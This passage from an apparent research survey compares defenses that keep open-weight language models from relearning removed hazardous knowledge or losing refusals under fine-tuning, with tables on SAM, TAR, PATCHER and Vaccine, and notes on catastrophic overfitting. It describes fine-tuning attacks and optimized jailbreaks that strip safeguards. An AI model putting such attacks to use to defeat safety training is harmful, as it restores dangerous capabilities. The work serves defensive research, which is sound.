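Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, considered attackers who change weights directly, for example by flipping bits in a computer's memory. They found the min-max problem awkward because training and the attack both change the same parameters, so they replaced the inner maximum with a formula that bounds how far any allowed change can shift the gap between two class scores. If no weight in the final layer changes by more than ε, the gap grows by at most 2ε times the sum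 of the absolute values of that layer's inputs. This bound holds for every attack within the ε limit, including ones nobody has tried. For a change in an earlier layer, the formula also multiplies by a norm for each hidden layer in between, so the bound can become very loose in a deep network.

### How well did it resist relearning?

Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a radius of 0.01. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 20 to 60 texts from the forget set, averaging the results over five random selections of texts. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the loss:

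- Randomized smoothing averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights.
- The gradient penalty adds the size of the gradient to the loss directly.
- Curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes a short distance away.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several checkpoints from the training run.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where 25% is guessing and Zephyr originally scored about 64%.

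| Unlearning method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| With randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
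| With weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

SAM did best against all three attacks, and against the weakest one it kept accuracy close to random guessing. But fine-tuning for one pass over 60 texts restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy. That attack takes at most 60 updates, fewer than the 64 in TAR's simulated attack.

SAM reduces to a gradient penalty in the derivation, yet after three passes over 20 texts, accuracy was 57% with the penalty and 41% with SAM. This suggests that the first-order argument doesn't fully explain SAM's advantage. The test isn't clean, though, because Fan and colleagues searched for the penalty's weight between 1 and 10, far above SAM's radius of 0.01.

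SAM itself reduced general knowledge only slightly. Most of the damage came from NPO, which left MMLU accuracy at 44%, while RMU left it at 57%. Adding SAM to RMU hardly helped. Three passes over 20 texts raised accuracy to 59% with SAM and 64% without it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between defense and attack, since RMU updates only three of the model's 32 layers and an attacker can change them all. Resistance improved when they extended the perturbation from those three layers to the first seven.

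SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated data, such as news articles or school mathematics problems. The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text. NPO reduced verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books from 99.6 to 0, with or without SAM. After relearning, the score was 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. For BBC news articles, the original model scored 58.3, and the scores after relearning were 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it.

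The Harry Potter test also shows what the radius does:

| Radius ρ | Verbatim recall after relearning | Answers about the books after relearning | Answers on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 67.5 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 70.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.01 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 |

At the largest radius, 0.1, the model lost much of its performance on the retained material. Fan and colleagues write that this radius keeps the model from forgetting effectively, but their scores suggest otherwise. The model still scored 0 on both forgetting measures before the attack, and its verbatim recall after the attack was the lowest of all.

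Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, applied the same derivation to training models that describe images to stop mentioning objects that aren't there. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an earlier unlearning method had cut the share of captions with such errors from 49.4% to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples brought it back to 48.9%. With SAM, the share was 34.4% before relearning and 34.6% after. In a second model, mPLUG-Owl-7B, SAM reduced the increase but didn't prevent it. The share rose from 37.3% to 45.8% with SAM and from 43.6% to 59.1% with the earlier method.

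### From weights to inputs and activations

SAM also made the unlearned models resist jailbreaks, which Fan and colleagues had not trained for. These jailbreaks were prompts that an optimizer searched for to get around the safeguard without changing the weights. Under attack, NPO alone lost much of its effect, while NPO with SAM or randomized smoothing lost none. Fan and colleagues trace the difference to the first few tokens of an answer, where a model unlearned with NPO alone still behaves much like the original. Smoothing makes the model behave differently from the start.

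Simple algebra explains part of the link between weights and inputs. If a layer computes Wx and an attacker adds η to the input x, the output changes by Wη. Changing the weights by (Wη)xᵀ/‖x‖² has the same effect on that input, and the size of this weight change is ‖Wη‖/‖x‖. A model that withstands all weight changes of this size therefore also withstands the corresponding input change. This argument covers small perturbations of an input, but a jailbreak adds a whole string of tokens.

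If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output for an input x shifts by ΔWx. A defender can therefore train the model to withstand shifts in its hidden activations, without simulating changes to the weights. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) do this in *Vaccine* while training a model to refuse harmful requests. They found that fine-tuning on data with more harmful examples shifted the activations further, and they suspected that this drift breaks the refusals.

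Vaccine computes the gradient of the refusal-training loss with respect to each attention layer's output. It shifts all these outputs in the direction that raises the loss, by a total length of ρ, and then updates the weights so that the model still refuses. Huang and colleagues note the resemblance to FGSM and SAM. The method lowered their measure of harmfulness after fine-tuning by up to 9.8% and performance on the users' own tasks by up to 1.8%. Their attacker was weaker than one who holds the weights, since the company ran the fine-tuning and users only uploaded data, some of it harmful.

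Perturbing activations falls between attacking inputs and attacking weights. As with images, the simulated attacker can choose a different shift for each example. A real fine-tuning attack has less freedom in this respect, because a single ΔW must produce the shifts for all inputs, but those shifts can be larger than ρ. Latent adversarial training, which Fan and colleagues list among earlier defenses for unlearning, also perturbs a model's internal activations.

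*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes VaccineBooster, a defense that combines Vaccine's perturbation with a simulated harmful update to the weights. Its designers argue that a later fine-tuning step would explore the neighborhood of activations that the defense protects. Whether it does depends on the neighborhood's radius, and they acknowledge that a larger radius makes the training objective harder to meet.

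### How far does one fine-tuning step go?

A rough calculation shows how small Fan and colleagues' ball is. Adam, the optimizer that most people use to fine-tune language models, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size. On the first step this leaves only the sign, so every weight moves by about the learning rate. For a model with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, the L2 distance is

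0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84

This is 84 times the radius of 0.01. Later steps partly cancel one another, but even 64 steps of this size in unrelated directions would add up to a distance of about 6.7.

Comparing the steps by distance alone exaggerates the difference, because SAM moves in the direction that changes the loss fastest, while Adam moves every weight by the same amount. To first order, SAM's step changes the loss by ρ‖g‖₂, and Adam's changes it by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Adam's step would therefore change the loss 84 times as much as SAM's if all gradient entries had the same size, and about 8 times as much if only 1% of the entries were nonzero and those were equal in size. In either case, the attacker's first full-sized step leaves the ball of radius ρ.

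The original model, with its knowledge intact, probably lies outside the ball of radius 0.01 too. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured how far unlearning moves the weights. They tested smaller models, and NPO moved a Llama model with 1 billion weights by 0.75 and one with 3 billion by 1.5. The radius is also much smaller relative to the weights than in the image experiments. If a typical weight in a 7-billion-weight model has size 0.01, the weights have a total norm of about 840. The radius is about 0.001% of that norm, compared with 0.5% for the image classifiers.

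### Why might protection reach beyond the ball?

Robustness to weight changes within a radius of 0.01 can't explain resistance to a fine-tuning attack that immediately moves the weights outside that radius, so training must also change the loss surface further out. If the curvature changes slowly across weight space, flattening the surface near the released weights also flattens a wider region.

In the one-weight model from the previous section, an attacker whose step size times curvature is 0.1 covers 90% of the distance to full recovery in about 22 steps. With a tenth of the curvature and the same step size, the attacker needs about 230. Lower curvature only delays the attacker, who can cancel the delay by making the step size ten times as large. Adam compensates automatically, because shrinking all gradients by the same factor leaves its steps practically unchanged.

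Against Adam, then, flatness must help other than by making gradients small. Perhaps it makes each text's gradient a poorer guide to the knowledge as a whole. Fan and colleagues' results fit this idea. They compared one pass over 60 texts with three passes over 20 texts, which gives the same number of examples. Both attacks raised accuracy to 63% against NPO alone. With SAM added, the 60 texts raised it to 55% and the 20 texts only to 41%, so variety in the data mattered more than repetition.

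Another possibility is that a resistant model's weights are further from the original model's. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found this pattern in image classifiers trained to forget particular images. With many unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the retained images brought accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% back to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. The more resistant methods had moved the weights further, and Siddiqui and colleagues designed new methods to do this.

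In language models, however, the distance the weights move during unlearning is a poor predictor of relearning. Chen and colleagues unlearned facts about fictional authors from the Llama model with 3 billion weights. Two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, moved the weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49. After fine-tuning on a mix of forget and retain data, the score for how much forgotten text an attacker could extract was 0.28 for NPO and 0.76 for RMU. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount of relearning was only −0.36 for distance, compared with −0.78 for a measure of which weights had changed.

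Chen and colleagues explain this through the gradient. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input. If the attacker's data never activate that input, fine-tuning can't change the weight. Changes to weights that matter mainly for the forgotten subject can therefore survive fine-tuning on other material. The protection weakens once the attacker has texts on the forgotten subject, because these activate the same inputs again.

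*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a related explanation in terms of activations. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's representations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. It reverses changes along minor directions much less. Neither explanation involves flatness, so SAM may work partly because it changes different weights or directions than plain unlearning does.

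None of these mechanisms fully blocks access to the knowledge. The flat region ends where the curvature rises again, and inactive weights start to move once the attacker finds data that activate them. Protection should therefore fade as an attack gets longer or its data more varied. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) saw this fading when they adapted Fan and colleagues' method to refusals and kept the attack going. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release.

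## How strong must the simulated attack be, and what does strength cost?

If protection fades as an attack gets longer, the obvious remedy is to train against longer attacks. This worked on images. Networks trained against many-step attacks lost some accuracy on clean images, but they withstood attacks that broke networks trained against a single step. The few experiments on weights suggest the same, but they don't show how much ability a model loses for each extra attack step in training.

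### One step or many steps on images

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on either clean images, FGSM images or PGD images. On handwritten digits they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. At this size, training against FGSM gave no robustness to PGD, and the networks also did poorly on clean digits. They had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. When the allowed change is small, the loss is often nearly linear over the whole range of allowed changes, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is good enough to train against.

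Training against PGD with 40 steps worked much better. The resulting network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under the 40-step attack. Stronger PGD attacks reduced accuracy only slowly, to 91.8% with 100 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. That last test takes 50 times as many gradient computations as a single 40-step run, yet accuracy was less than four points lower. On CIFAR-10 the training attack had only seven steps, and increasing the test attack from seven to 20 steps also lowered accuracy by about four points.

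Extra PGD steps matter so little because they can't leave the ball. The loss rises quickly over the first few steps and then levels off, as further steps only search the same ball a little more thoroughly. A larger ε strengthens the attack by enlarging the ball. The digit network kept its accuracy for changes of up to 0.3, the size used in training, and lost it abruptly when changes were slightly larger. So a defender working with images needs an attack that searches the ball well, and should not count on much protection outside it.

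Each PGD step takes one gradient computation. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per update, so training against seven PGD steps needs about eight, and training against 40 steps needs about 41.

The network must also be large enough. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny digit classifier, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Even small networks became accurate with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they ended up giving every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. The researchers' explanation is that a simple boundary may be enough to separate two groups of points, but separating the boxes around those points can take a much more complicated one.

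Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by an amount that depended on the task. On digits, clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it fell by about eight points. Robey and colleagues found the same tradeoff in experiments with BETA when they changed only the number of attack steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps raised robust accuracy at the last checkpoint and lowered clean accuracy, each by almost four points.

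### How far do 64 attack steps reach?

A fine-tuning attacker can move the weights any distance, whereas PGD keeps the perturbed input within a fixed radius of the original. Each extra fine-tuning step can bring the attacker closer to a good solution and also move the weights further from where they started. The number of attack steps, K, therefore acts as both PGD's step count and its radius.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with K = 64 and tested it mostly with attacks of 500 steps, almost eight times as long. They ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the other two. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent. LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, came second to TAR in all three subjects.

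| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defense | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| WMDP, LLMU after attack | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| MMLU, no defense | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| MMLU, TAR before attack | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The biosecurity results are the most informative because the undefended model scored 45 points above guessing in that subject, but only about 22 points above in the other two. After the attacks, the TAR model was still about 10 points above guessing. These scores are averages over attacks, so they are weak evidence of what someone could achieve by trying several attacks and using the best one.

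TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, they succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the ordinary one (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten, from 8.1 to 6.3.

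The gain in biosecurity came mainly from the simulated attacks, since the initial safeguard alone did no better than LLMU. To test the effect of attack length, Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on held-out hazardous biology text. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then dropped. With larger K, it stayed at a higher level and dropped later. The researchers note that earlier work on small text classifiers also found that longer simulated attacks helped.

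This sweep is the closest weight-space counterpart to the comparison between FGSM and PGD, and it supports the same conclusion. But it covers one model and one attack, and the results are loss curves. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report WMDP or MMLU accuracy for each K, so a defender can't use the sweep to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a longer simulated attack suppresses or how much it reduces general ability.

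The protection extended well beyond the 64-step attacks simulated in training. In one 1,000-step attack on the final model, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7, whereas LLMU's protection failed in under 20 steps. For about the first 200 steps, the model's predictions stayed close to the uniform distribution that TAR trains for. When the researchers repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orderings of the data, the loss plateau was consistent across runs for 500 steps, after which the outcomes varied.

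### What does the simulated attack cost to run?

TAR runs 750 rounds of 64 attack steps, for a total of 48,000 updates, which equals 96 separate attacks of 500 steps each. A real attacker needs compute for only one attack at a time.

The total would be much higher if the defender ran each attack length separately. Suppose the defender wants to see the model after 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 attack steps. Sixteen separate attacks would take

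4 + 8 + 12 + … + 64 = 544 steps

per round, or 408,000 in all. TAR's reuse of checkpoints from a single 64-step run cuts this by a factor of 8.5. The defender still has to compute the tamper-resistance gradient at each of the 16 checkpoints. Adding one gradient for the retain loss gives 81 gradient computations for a single update of the released model.

Memory is a constraint too. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Averaging the losses from all the checkpoints before computing a gradient would have required storing every checkpoint's intermediate results at once, so they computed each gradient as the attack ran and kept only the running sum. They also moved the outer loop's optimizer data out of GPU memory during the simulated attack.

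Even with reused checkpoints, the number of attack updates grows in proportion to K. Matching the 500 steps of the test attacks would have taken 375,000 updates. The researchers chose 64 steps as a compromise between robustness and computing time, and they say the computation required is an obstacle to using TAR on larger models.

### Can a defender reuse the same attack?

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method that makes long simulated attacks affordable by running fewer of them. PATCHER protects refusals. It alternates between two stages:

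1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, called the attack vector.
2. The defender goes back to the original weights and trains them for 1,000 updates, adding the same δ each time to see how the attacked model would behave.

The loss in the second stage is

α · L(θ + δ; refusals) + (1 − α) · L(θ; refusals)

where L is cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack and the second trains it to refuse as released. In the main experiments α is 0.5, and the defender goes through both stages 15 times.

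PATCHER uses 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defender updates, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with 64 in TAR. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million steps. PATCHER needs fewer steps because it treats δ as constant while θ changes over a thousand updates. TAR relies on the same assumption, but for only one update at a time.

The researchers justify long simulated attacks with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, measured as a share of the true gradient. They assume that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent on the same data as the simulated one, with a small step size s. Then, to first order,

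error ≤ s · M · T_test + s · M′ · G · (T_test − T_train)

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and the simulated attack. M and M′ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The second term shrinks as T_train approaches T_test, which is the argument for a longer simulated attack.

The first term comes from ignoring the attack's path, so it does not shrink, even if the two attacks are equally long. Before it is simplified to first order, the term is 1/(1 − sM)ᵀ − 1, where T is T_test. In the one-weight model, where sM was 0.1, this expression equals the defender's error exactly, a factor of about 850 after 64 steps. The theory guarantees steady improvement only while the total error is below 1. For the 2,000-step attacks in PATCHER's experiments, keeping the first term alone below 1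 would require sM to be below about 0.00035. So the bound gives a reason to simulate longer attacks, but it doesn't establish that the resulting gradient is accurate.

The experiments give more direct support. The researchers varied the length of the simulated attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and then attacked each version with a mix of harmful examples and school mathematics problems. With 50 simulated steps, the defense was not robust. It improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and beyond that the gains shrank. The researchers suggest this is because real attackers use different data, so a very long simulated attack reaches weights that a real attack would not.

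They also varied how long the defender keeps the same attack vector. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model answered fully in each of three collections.

| Defender updates per simulated attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training, no simulated attack | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
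| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |

An attack vector evidently keeps much of its usefulness for hundreds of updates but gradually loses some, since the success rate on AdvBench doubled between 200 and 1,000 updates. The main experiments used 1,000, which was the weakest of the three settings and required the least compute.

On the 1.5-billion-weight model, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training and 2.5 hours for TAR. A version that runs the attack and the defense in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed about twice the total memory. Although this version has to use attack vectors computed from slightly outdated weights, it was nearly as robust on AdvBench as the standard version, at 19.0%.

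In the same tests, the TAR model answered 91.2% of the AdvBench requests after the attack, far more than the model with ordinary refusal training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated attack's length, because the two methods also use different losses. The sweep from 50 to 300 steps is better evidence of that effect, since it changes only the length.

Even if long attacks take little compute to simulate, the defender cannot win by simulating a longer one, because the attacker can respond by running one that is longer still. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released weights. This problem does not arise with images, where the attacker can also add steps after release, but ε remains fixed and the extra steps soon stop helping.

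### How much ability does the model lose?

The main way to trade ability for resistance in TAR is to raise λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance gradient. Tamirisa and colleagues tried two values of λ_TR, with the weight on the retain loss fixed at 1. The table shows these results alongside their tests of TAR's two stages. All scores are percentages for the biosecurity safeguard.

| Version | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
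|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| TAR without the initial safeguard | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by 4.7 points and MMLU by 7.8. Tamirisa and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image models.

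The same table shows that with a weight of 1, the training loop lowered post-attack accuracy by almost 22 points relative to the initial safeguard, while MMLU rose by about 3 points. The loop trains on ordinary text in every round, which probably repaired some of the damage from the initial safeguard. Most of the resistance added after that safeguard therefore came without any loss in MMLU, and only the last few points lowered it substantially. Two settings are too few to show at what weight MMLU starts to fall.

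MMLU also overstates how much of a model's general ability TAR preserves. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on two versions of the TAR biosecurity model that its developers released. The developers trained the second version after finding that the retain data for the first contained biology text the model was supposed to forget.

| Test | Original model | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
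|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The second version lost about a sixth of its MMLU score and nearly all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues found that its output was often nonsense. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can miss this, because picking one of four letters doesn't require writing a coherent paragraph. The last row shows that the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests unrelated to biology. The researchers suspect that the new training made it forget some of its earlier refusal training.

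TAR also made the model worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked each version 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a second language model to predict. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second, whose answers were often garbled. Cleaning the retain data had made the unlearning more thorough, which also removed more of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

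*TamperBench* reports a similar trade-off for a released TAR model. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The highest harmfulness score that any attack achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model.

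Honest users should still be able to fine-tune a tamper-resistant model, since that is a main reason for releasing weights. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by training two TAR models on economics texts. The biosecurity model's accuracy on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security model's accuracy on the economics questions rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its WMDP score fell slightly.

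That is encouraging, though it covers only one subject and includes no undefended model to show how much improvement to expect. But when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model's general ability also ends up low. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a user could accidentally end up with a poor model if their data contain text on the forgotten subject.

### Is it the same trade-off?

On images, training against a stronger attack has increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy, and BETA's comparison of two step counts shows both effects. For model weights, TAR's sweep of K shows that longer simulated attacks produce more resistance, but it doesn't measure ability. TAR's comparison of loss weights does measure ability, but it leaves the attack unchanged. It is reasonable to expect that longer simulated attacks also reduce ability, but these experiments don't show it.

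PATCHER's results point the other way in one respect. As α rose from 0.1 to 1, which puts more weight on the attacked model, resistance improved steadily and the paper's ability score barely moved. That score was accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning on data that included such problems, so it mostly measures how well the model can still learn. At α = 1, training became unstable and could leave a model that gave incoherent answers.

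A deeper difference is that damaging an image classifier lowers its robustness score, while damaging a language model can raise its tamper-resistance score. An image classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed attacks. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a robust accuracy of only 10%. But a language model that has lost all its knowledge gets a perfect post-attack score, as long as fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back.

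Two older methods that Tamirisa and colleagues adapted to language models show how this can mislead. SOPHON, originally a defense for image classifiers and image generators, held biosecurity accuracy to 28.3% after the attacks, better than TAR's 35.2%. But its MMLU accuracy before the attacks was 27.2%, barely above guessing. MLAC, originally for small text classifiers, kept 49.1% on MMLU, but its biosecurity accuracy rose to 50.6% after the attacks. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks also became useless when trained against a strong attack, but their failure would have been visible in the robustness score.

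Some of TAR's resistance may have the same source. A defender can accept, and may even welcome, damage that appears only after an attack, but not damage to the released model. The collapse on GSM8K shows that TAR does a lot of damage before any attack. An evaluation therefore needs to report the post-attack score alongside several measures of the released model's ability, including some that require it to generate text.

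Nobody has established whether a larger model would ease the trade-off, as it did for images. Tamirisa and colleagues varied K only on a model with 8 billion weights, and the PATCHER paper varied the attack length only on one with 1.5 billion. The benefit may not carry over from images, where extra capacity helps the defender fit a more complicated boundary and the attacker cannot change the network. With open weights, the attacker also gets the extra capacity and can use it to relearn.

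Existing defenses may also fall short of the best available trade-off between resistance to tampering and general ability. *TamperBench* describes a search over the settings of two defenses on three models. The defenses were Booster, which simulates a single harmful step, and a version of TAR. The search used a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning TAR cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned version also lost less general ability than the default one. But under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 in every case, with or without tuning.

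## Can tamper-resistance training fail by catastrophic overfitting?

The tuned defenses in *TamperBench* withstood the weak attack used for tuning but failed against a stronger one. Image classifiers can show an extreme form of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which a robust network suddenly loses its robustness to strong attacks during training but still resists the weak attack it trains against. Two findings about TAR resemble catastrophic overfitting. One differs from it in an important way. The other may be a case of it, but the published experiments don't include the measurement needed to tell.

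### The collapse on images

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. They wanted to speed up adversarial training by replacing PGD with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, plain FGSM training produced a network with 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% against a strong PGD attack. When they stopped training before robust accuracy collapsed, it was 38.9%.

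Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked such a run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good stand-in for PGD, which takes more compute.

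Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) define it as a sudden rise in accuracy under a weak attack used for training and a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test images. They also produced it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. After the collapse with FGSM, small perturbations fooled the network better than large ones, while in the DeepFool case the attack's perturbations had become too small to fool it. In both cases, the defender kept training against a simulated attack that no longer worked.

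### Why does the training attack stop working?

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away:

cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) )

They call the average of this cosine gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. The network still had adversarial examples, but the gradient at the original image no longer pointed toward them. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the network look robust because an attack that follows the gradient misses the adversarial examples.

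Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed in *SORA* how uneven the loss becomes. They took a network that had collapsed when trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. If the training attack always has the same size and varies little in direction, the network can learn to classify inputs correctly at that distance without doing so at every smaller distance.

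Researchers disagree more about why training leads there. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse on purpose in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They gave each image a faint pattern determined by its label. With perturbations limited to 4/255 or 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images, but it collapsed when the added pattern was about as strong as the limit. The network ignored much weaker patterns, and much stronger ones were enough to classify the images robustly. The researchers conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets a network use easy features instead of learning robust ones.

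*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a particular answer. It reports that the perturbations computed for a collapsed network contain a pattern specific to each class, so the network can partly predict the label from the perturbation itself. Fine-tuning on clean images reversed the collapse only briefly.

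### What happens to the weights?

Pan (2026) looked at where the weights go during the collapse, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights w every 100 batches, where a batch is the group of images used for one update. Each time, Pan also saved a moving average of the weights, w̄, which changes slowly:

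w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that the steep part of the fall took about 75 batches. The table compares a checkpoint from before the collapse with one from after it.

| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
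| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Robust accuracy of the averaged weights | 44–46% | 44–46% |

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, mostly after the midpoint. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to keep gradient descent away from the collapsed weights, or to bring it back once it has drifted there.

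A slightly stronger test attack would not have exposed the problem either. Robust accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, even though ten-step PGD broke the network.

Two warning signs preceded the collapse. The cosine between the training attack and PGD declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell. About 16% of the initially robust images also became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did, and the network had tended to classify these by a narrow margin.

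The averaged weights didn't collapse partly because they change slowly. After 75 batches, more than 96% of the average still comes from weights saved before the collapse began. But slowness can't be the full explanation, because in seven of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan also examined from an existing benchmark, the average never collapsed. In the other four, it collapsed between 6 and 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

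### Random starts, gradient alignment and resets

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the box. With a step of 10/255, this gave 46.1% robust accuracy after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.7% after 69 minutes for seven-step PGD. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3, where Mądry and colleagues had found FGSM training useless, it gave 88.8% robust accuracy, compared with 89.9% for PGD.

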